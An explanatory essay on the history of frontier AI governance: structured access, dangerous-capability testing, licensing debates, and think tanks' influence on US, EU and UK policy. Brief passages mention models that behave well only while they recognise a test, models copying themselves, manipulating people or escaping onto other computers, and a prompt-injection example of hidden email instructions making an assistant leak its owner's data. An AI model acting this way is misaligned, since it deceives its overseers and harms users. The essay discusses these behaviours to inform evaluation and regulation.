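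ChatGPT then drew governments' attention to AI. In spring 2023 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to discuss the risks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The public seemed receptive too. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported official approval of some AI systems before release, and a later one that found 70%, though the questions may have differed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank where one of the co-authors worked, justified their paper in *Paper launch* by pointing to six months of rapid advances.

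The word "longtermist" had probably also become a political liability after the collapse of FTX, whose founder was the best-known longtermist donor. In 2021 and early 2022, writers put "longtermist AI governance" in their titles, but the abstracts of the field's main 2023 papers mention neither longtermism nor effective altruism. People chose their words deliberately. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised readers who spoke to policymakers to avoid terms with needlessly negative connotations.

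The collapse of FTX explains why the field's vocabulary changed better than it explains why its subject changed, because researchers were already working on the release of language models before the collapse. GPT-3 probably started the change in subject, and demand from governments made it much faster.

### Letting people use a model without giving it away

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, studied how developers could limit misuse without keeping their models entirely private. In *Structured access* (2022), he argued that publishing only part of a model rarely works, because good and bad uses rely on the same information. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the full chatbot, and the release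 was of no use to anyone else.

But a model is also a tool, and people can use a tool without being able to copy it. Under structured access, the developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. It needs two kinds of control:

- **Use controls** limit who can use the model and for what. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 to extract keywords, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses case by case.
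- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop people from getting around those limits. The developer keeps the model's parameters secret, and may cap each customer's requests so that nobody can train a copy on the answers.

Under structured access, the developer can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful, which is impossible once a model has been published. For this reason, Shevlane did not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. Staged release was also a crude safeguard, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

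Shevlane wanted outside researchers to be able to study private models through the same systems. He also suggested a central organisation that would host models for many developers and decide who could use each one. Most companies have instead kept those decisions for themselves.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Structured access is of limited use if the developer doesn't know what its model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed testing whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it is inclined to do so. Its 21 authors included Dafoe, Bengio and Clark, and Shevlane had moved to Google DeepMind.

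They listed nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception, helping to build weapons, and escaping onto other computers. Tests for these would affect decisions throughout a model's life:

1. Before training a large model, the developer tests smaller ones and tries to predict what the large one will be able to do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests and pauses if the results are alarming enough.
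3. Before release, outside auditors test the model too, and the results determine whether the developer releases it and with what safeguards.
4. After release, the developer keeps testing, because users discover new abilities and the developer may connect the model to new tools.

If a model has the abilities needed for extreme harm, the developer should treat it as highly dangerous, even without evidence that anyone will misuse it. The Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources, and Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

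A regulator can learn more from an alarming test result than from a reassuring one, because a good result can be misleading. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when asked to reason step by step. A company could also train a model to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it lasts, and Kaplan's 2026 comparison of Anthropic's models suggests that this is no longer hypothetical.

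### What did "Frontier AI Regulation" propose?

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The definition leaves out specialised systems, such as a drug-discovery program that suggested 40,000 toxic molecules, because developers can foresee the dangers of such systems more easily. It includes models that could be dangerous, because some of the rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was.

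The paper said this was too vague for a law and suggested a compute threshold as one possible starting point. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier AI as work that goes beyond existing abilities, so that a regulator wouldn't have to judge the danger first. The disagreement continues, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold.

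The paper gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with these models:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** New abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, as Ganguli and colleagues had warned, and nobody can test for every possible one.
- **Deployment safety.** Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Someone could, for example, hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send them its owner's private data.
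- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but using one is cheap. In 2023 people posted Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its announcement, against Meta's terms.

Rules for hospitals or power stations would not cover a criminal who downloads a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to start during development. Under their proposal, experts, companies and the public would first develop safety standards. Developers would then register and report their work, with protection for whistleblowers. Finally, the government would enforce the standards, possibly through fines or licences.

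The standards would require risk assessments, outside testing and continued monitoring. They would also link each model's assessed risk to the way its developer could release it:

| Assessed risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None that is severe | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| Uncertain | An assistant that can summarise scientific papers but has no new ideas | Watch closely, perhaps for 12 months, and keep the model from high-risk users |
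| Severe in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check customers' identities, block dangerous uses and monitor the rest |
| Severe and hard to control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Regulators could require a licence to release a model, as with medicines, or to develop one, as with experimental aircraft. Licensing development is much more intrusive, but licensing only release wouldn't stop somebody from stealing a dangerous model beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

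### A survey of experts

The paper repeatedly cited a GovAI survey as evidence of support for such standards. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied (55.4%), and 25 of them worked at those companies.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous abilities, outside audits, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Agreement was lowest, at about 42%, for having companies notify each other before releasing powerful models.

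Company staff agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they were less keen on notifying a government before release (0.5 against 1.5) and on pausing development after finding dangerous abilities (1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else). These last two differences were not statistically significant.

The survey is good evidence that people in this small field agreed on a list of sensible precautions, but weak evidence that they agreed about laws, because the statements were abstract and described what companies should do, not what governments should require. GovAI also chose the experts, mostly from people with a record in this area, and a safety engineer from the nuclear industry might have answered differently.

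### The argument over licensing

Licensing drew the most criticism. In June 2023, shortly before the paper came out, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would help the largest companies and harm everyone else. They warned that if thousands of products relied on the same few models, one security flaw could affect them all. They also expected enforcement to get harder as training got cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train, and thought licensing could gain a few years at most.

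Anderljung and colleagues had recognised the danger to competition, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* added that a safety rule doesn't have to be a plot by established companies, since some of their challengers wanted government action too. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice, both outside the industry, backed a licensing plan like that of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. Licensing could therefore have honest motives, but it would still be hardest on a company about to catch up with the leaders. Gaining only a few years could still be very valuable if people used the time to prepare, for example by making DNA manufacturers screen their orders.

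Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had given feedback on the paper but strongly disagreed with it. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, just as nobody can make a pen or a computer safe. Regulators would therefore have to keep people away from the full models, and the few companies and officials with access would become dangerously powerful. He thought society would be safer if everyone could use the best AI to defend itself.

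Anderljung and colleagues called open models "an important public good", but wanted developers to hold back dangerous ones until they could release them safely, as security researchers do with software flaws. Shevlane doubted that open release spreads power very evenly, since an employee who can download surveillance software still can't use it on the boss. Howard's worry about concentrated power is serious, but his remedy, open release, can't be undone, so it is a poor choice for any ability that helps attackers much more than defenders.

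Howard also thought the law should regulate how people use AI, because a model does no harm until somebody uses it. This works well for hospitals and banks, which the law can easily reach, but less well for terrorists. Companies also often use a new model themselves before releasing it. But a regulator can judge a particular use more easily than a "dangerous capability", a term that Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* describes as hard to put into practice. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. Unlike a drug, a model can change after approval, by gaining abilities from new tools.

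Howard pointed out that many of the people credited on *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) had connections to OpenAI and Google. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research lab as an affiliation, including three of the six lead authors, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. *Frontier AI regulation* disclosed these affiliations, warned that companies might capture the regulator, and said that not every author endorsed every claim. Sara Hooker, one of the eight, later became a leading critic of compute thresholds. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have outsiders check the proposals, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. OpenAI also did not support every strict proposal that followed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor then vetoed.

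### From proposals to rules

Companies adopted parts of the plan first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each described dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards a model would need if it had them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. But companies can rewrite their own rules, and in 2025 OpenAI said it might relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

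GovAI researchers had meanwhile become more cautious about detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommended that governments begin with broad principles and close supervision, and add specific rules as they learned what worked. The EU and California both gave companies a lot of discretion in writing their own safety frameworks.

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting. Under the code, companies with the most capable models must consider four risks: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are very close to the four examples of dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. California's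 SB 53 became law in September 2025.

| | EU (AI Act and code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Each signatory writes one that follows the code | Each large developer writes and publishes its own |
| Reporting | To the EU's AI Office, around the time of release | To the public at release, and to the state within 15 days of a critical incident |
| Outside testing | Usually required | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used it |
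| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Licence | No | No |

Both therefore adopted the proposals on standards and reporting but left out licensing. SB 53 is the weaker law because a company can satisfy much of it by publishing a plan and following it.

In the United States, the larger dispute is now about federal law. Dozens of AI bills are before Congress (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within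 hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July.

Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. This would be the closest Congress has come to licensing, which would require companies to wait for permission. Under the draft, they could go ahead unless the government acted in time to block them.

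Supporters of open models are still among the main opponents of regulating frontier AI. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complains that some of them accuse a bill of "killing open source" even though in practice it would restrict only closed models. He argues that no law can address catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any model. He is right if an open model could ever cause a catastrophe, but an American law would have little power over the best open models, because most of them come from China.

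## How did the field's ideas reach policymakers?

By the time Congress was debating frontier AI bills in 2026, people from the field had been working inside governments for about five years. Others had trained congressional staff, served on official commissions, testified at hearings and answered public consultations. Nearly everyone who describes this influence has a reason to exaggerate it, because think tanks want to impress donors and their opponents want to show that billionaires wrote the rules.

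### Taking government jobs

After leaving CSET in 2021, Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) published by Congress, and in July 2022 he became head of RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. By 2024 he was the White House special adviser for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Saif Khan, who had mapped the chip supply chain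 for CSET, joined the National Security Council.

In Britain, Markus Anderljung of GovAI was seconded to the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the government's AI Safety Institute.

An official can turn an idea into a rule much faster than a researcher can. But officials work for politicians with their own aims, so a think tank's former staff may end up carrying out a policy the think tank never proposed.

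### Placing and paying staff

TechCongress, a nonprofit started in 2016, places technologists in congressional offices for about a year. Open Philanthropy later created a similar technology policy fellowship. In 2022, the consultants who ran it turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon pays the fellows, and their host offices direct their work.

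In October 2023, *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows were working for three senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Senator Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law. Later, the *Washington Examiner*'s *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Many fellows went on to take permanent government jobs.

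Critics call this arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and doesn't choose fellows for their beliefs. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, describes a similar arrangement in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

The sums were small by Washington standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*), more than 20 times Horizon's first grant. But fellows can be worth more than they cost, because few congressional offices have anyone else who understands AI. There is no longer a shortage of people who want such work. The Federation of American Scientists drew 3,700 applicants for a 2026 programme on AI safety and public policy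 (FAS, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*).

### Commissions, hearings and consultations

The National Security Commission on AI gave outside experts an official platform. Schmidt chaired it, and its members included Matheny and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Its final report, published in March 2021, was about 750 pages long. Its recommendations included export controls on China and spending $32 billion a year on non-military AI research.

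The same few institutions appeared repeatedly at hearings. On 19 September 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on advanced technologies from Gregory Allen of CSIS, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET (U.S. Senate, 2023). Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott had written that April that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the document wasn't final.

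The channels also overlapped. When Matheny gave evidence on military AI in April 2023, he could introduce himself as a former White House official, a former head of IARPA and a member of the commission (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Consultations were the most open channel, since anybody can respond to one, but usually the weakest, since officials can ignore the responses. They were more useful in Brussels than in Washington because the European Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021 and legislators spent nearly three years amending it.

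### What would show that the field had influence?

The best evidence that the field's ideas reached policymakers is confirmation, from an official or a leaked email, that a researcher wrote part of a rule. The main question left is how much of that text stayed in the final version.

Shared wording is the next kind of evidence of influence, especially when the phrase or number is unusual. In May 2024, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI policy plan from a group of senators called the AI Working Group, adopted the commission's figure of $32 billion a year and named the commission as its source. The commission clearly influenced the plan, though the senators only encouraged their colleagues to spend the money. Shared wording can mislead when both sides took it from somewhere else.

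Timing mostly helps to rule out claims of influence, since a paper can't have caused a decision that came before it. The hardest question is what policymakers would have done anyway. An expert may have handed a good report to politicians who were already writing the law, as with the Nunn–Lugar Act.

### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Of all the policies the field has tried to influence, this one has the best-documented path from think tanks to government. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the restrictions. Allen called CSET and the commission "the two most influential" outside institutions thinking through possible policies. By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan and Khan had joined the administration, along with Tarun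 Chhabra, who had also written for CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They had been told as early as the presidential transition to work on controls for chipmaking equipment.

The rules went further than the published advice. Khan had wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips, but the administration cut it off from the best AI chips as well as from the equipment. Khan was in government by then and may have changed his mind.

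Much of the policy had other origins. The first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. When that did little harm, the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It also pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales by ASML. McGuire himself said the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, and Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials feel they had to act quickly.

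Accounts also differ in whom they credit for the controls. The Wire China's sources describe Chhabra as a key architect, the news site Semafor described Buchanan in similar terms, and *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) described Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that way.

Shared wording is poor evidence of influence here. The commission had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Sullivan rejected that goal in almost the same words, saying that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

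Some new restriction on Chinese chipmaking would probably have come without CSET, but it is less likely to have come so soon, or to have focused so heavily on AI, without officials who had already spent years on the subject. The field had doubts, however, about the aim it had helped advance. Open Philanthropy had justified its first grant to CSET with Danzig's warning against the single-minded pursuit of superiority. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* quotes the Commerce Department's stated purpose of limiting China's access to chips "used in military applications". Supporters can argue that a large lead would give American companies time to be careful, though the rules didn't require them to use it that way.

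### The executive order of October 2023

Senator Ted Cruz and RAND agree that RAND contributed to Biden's order on AI, but they differ over how much. Although the order covered workers, civil rights, privacy and much else, the dispute concerns section 4, on safety and security. In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz claimed that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting that section. He cited *Politico*'s report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had told his staff, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND's analyses had "informed" it.

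Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six recommendations that Alstott had made to the Senate in September. Readers can check this by comparing the short recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) with the text of the order (Federal Register, 2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large training runs | Required reporting, but only for clusters roughly ten times larger. Asked for rules on foreign customers, not all customers |
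| Developers protect frontier models from theft | Made developers describe their security, without setting a standard for it |
| Independent assessors review frontier models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Made developers report the results of safety tests. Gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government can share safety problems without penalty | Created no general scheme |
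| Gene synthesis companies check their customers | Relied on conditions attached to federal research funding |
| They also screen orders for dangerous sequences | Relied on the same funding conditions |

The order therefore covered most of Alstott's subjects, though usually in a weaker form. Cruz's "all six" is an exaggeration because the order left out Alstott's most demanding idea, a review that could stop a release.

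The closest match is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which appears in both texts. RAND was not the only possible source even for this number, since Anderljung and colleagues had used it as an example in July. The match is good evidence that the order drew on the field, but weaker evidence of which member of the field influenced the White House.

The White House also had other reasons to issue an executive order on AI. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and in July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and protect them from theft. Even without RAND, there would almost certainly have been an order that addressed the most powerful models. RAND's help probably mattered most for the technical details, such as the reporting of computing clusters.

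### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, such as choosing job applicants or grading exams, so a model with no single purpose didn't fit. The Future of Life Institute and several research groups used the consultation that summer to argue that the Act should cover general-purpose systems too, and the institute kept lobbying in Brussels until the negotiations ended. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

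The timing supports part of this claim. The member states first put general-purpose AI into their version of the text in November 2021, though mainly to exempt it. France proposed real duties in May 2022, and the member states agreed on a version of them that December, six days after the release of ChatGPT. Such a text takes months to negotiate, so ChatGPT can't be the reason it covered general-purpose AI.

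But the institute was not alone in wanting such rules. In April 2023, AI Now and more than 50 other experts and organisations, many of them critics of the focus on extreme risk, published a brief arguing that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. Smaller European firms that built products on other companies' models had a commercial reason to want the original developers to bear the duties. The two levels of duty also resemble the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which places extra obligations on the largest online platforms because of their systemic risks.

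The rules also faced heavy lobbying. OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for these models with codes of conduct, which would have helped the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. The duties survived in reduced form.

There is no public record of a researcher drafting the chapter. The campaign probably did the most good in 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone else was paying attention to the gap. By 2023, so many people wanted to fill it that one group's contribution is very hard to isolate. The field's role in applying the Act is much clearer, because Anderljung and Bengio helped lead the work on its code of practice.

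### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that created no new regulator and contained little about extreme risks. Eight months later the government hosted a summit on those risks. According to *Politico*, researchers affiliated with effective altruism and concerned with long-term risks had come to "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI.

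Appointments to the UK government's new AI taskforce are the best evidence that the field's ideas reached policymakers. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in April 2023 about a race to "God-like AI", became chair of the taskforce in June. Its advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. The taskforce recruited researchers quickly, partly from the organisations that philanthropists had been funding, and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

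The government's vocabulary changed too. In September 2023, two months after *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, it renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. For the summit it defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Anderljung and colleagues had also written "highly capable", but their definition included the possibility of dangerous abilities and the government's did not. By then companies were using the word "frontier" as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July.

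At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The guests came from several of the field's networks. Schmidt's group also took part, according to SCSP's *2023 End of the Year Review* (2023).

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after Brexit, which gave him his own reason to act on AI. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government had announced the taskforce and its £100 million in April, before most of the events that people now credit with prompting it to act. Sunak might well have held an AI summit without the field's help, but he seems much less likely to have focused it on catastrophic risk or followed it with a state institute able to test companies' models.

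This is the best evidence for Dafoe's "field-building model", in which research is valuable mostly because it makes trusted experts available at the right time. The government needed people who understood the subject, and some were ready to start. It didn't adopt a treaty or a licensing law from the literature.

### How long did the gains last?

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The two institutes survived under new names and kept testing advanced models, so their work changed less than their politics. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one, set up under Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

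The export controls weakened in a less orderly way. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) notes that Trump's administration rescinded the last of Biden's chip rules, which would have restricted sales to most of the world. In August 2025 the administration also let Nvidia and AMD sell some restricted AI chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, but it tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment that same month. Influence that depends on a few well-placed people can disappear when they leave, and former officials told The Wire China that the National Security Council and other bodies behind the policy had lost much of their expertise. One compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

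Some of the ideas came back without those people. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's advisers were about to adopt many of the Biden-era policies they had criticised. A draft order would have asked companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. According to Tech Policy Press, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to the president, and he withdrew the order just before the signing ceremony. Someone familiar with the conversations dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". A Lawfare article described the draft as about as mild as a serious response could be, and expressed more concern that the White House had no reliable process for settling such disagreements.

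Trump signed a weaker order in June. Defense One (2026) reports that it cut the 90 days to 30 and barred agencies from requiring licences or clearance before release. The text in the Federal Register makes participation voluntary and lets companies ask the government whether a model is advanced enough to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

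The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. The White House was considering whether to make these promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the companies in December to set deadlines. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

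Brundage and colleagues proposed outside audits of AI developers in 2020, but the evidence that the field influenced the Accord is weaker than for the 2023 order. Nobody has shown that a researcher drafted the Accord, and its design could have come from ordinary corporate practice, since financial law already requires large companies to have internal controls, auditors and a board that reviews their findings. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer may also have done more to persuade the White House than six years of papers on auditing. The field had mostly worked out the difficult details in advance, such as how much an auditor needs to see and who should pay. The companies will pay these auditors themselves and can stop doing so because the Accord is voluntary.

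## What do critics say about its money, framing and membership?

The personal networks that gave the field access to governments also made it easy to criticize. In October 2023 *Politico* published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the congressional fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy was paying through the Horizon Institute. Other critics object to the field's attention to extreme risks or its lack of diversity. Some members think it produced too many papers and campaigned too little.

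### Did ties to AI companies bias the agenda?

*Politico*'s most serious evidence was Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and a year later Open Philanthropy made its large grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. When the article came out, Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board, Matheny was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The Horizon fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

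Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort, and some organisations already practise it. Transformer, for example, disclosed in its article on the field's insularity that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder.

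Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own. Horizon said it didn't choose fellows for their beliefs, but an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity. The early fellows probably shared the funder's concerns more often than a random group of technologists would have, though nobody required them to.

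Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Researchers at RAND and CNAS, which both received its funding, did support licensing, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman. But Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". If the researchers had been following Anthropic's wishes, they would presumably have opposed it too.

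Some effective altruists suspected the opposite bias, that friendships with people at Anthropic made Open Philanthropy reluctant to fund anyone who wanted to stop the companies. Karnofsky's move to Anthropic in January 2025 did not reassure them. These connections are real, but people have cited them in support of such different accusations that no one can tell from the ties which way the funding was biased.

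A funder can also shape a field by choosing whom to pay, even if it changes nobody's conclusions. Berger and Oehlsen point out that Open Philanthropy gave the top prize in an essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged its views. They also say they often find proposed rules on smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive". A researcher who wants stricter rules on hiring software may therefore need another donor.

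By 2025, conservative journalists and technology investors were also criticizing the field's funding, but for different reasons. The Washington Examiner focused on Horizon fellows' work on export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy the best chips before foreign customers could. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so the article showed only that the fellow could have influenced it. A person close to Horizon said its fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

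In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state AI laws, had started that summer with more than $100 million, over 30 times Horizon's first grant. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026 the *Examiner* reported on Buchanan's White House salary, and Sacks attacked Anthropic's federal bill. The critics of 2023 had feared that the network would help big technology companies, while many critics in 2025 and 2026 thought it would hold American industry back.

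### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper rejected the letter. They replied that it focused on imaginary digital minds and left out the exploitation of workers, the copying of people's data and the growing power of a few companies.

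Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. An idea's origins don't show that it is false, and many people worry about AI without holding any of these views. They made a stronger argument about engineering, which was that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose, so developers should build systems for specific tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* had also warned that nobody can test a general-purpose model for every dangerous ability, but concluded that such models need special rules.

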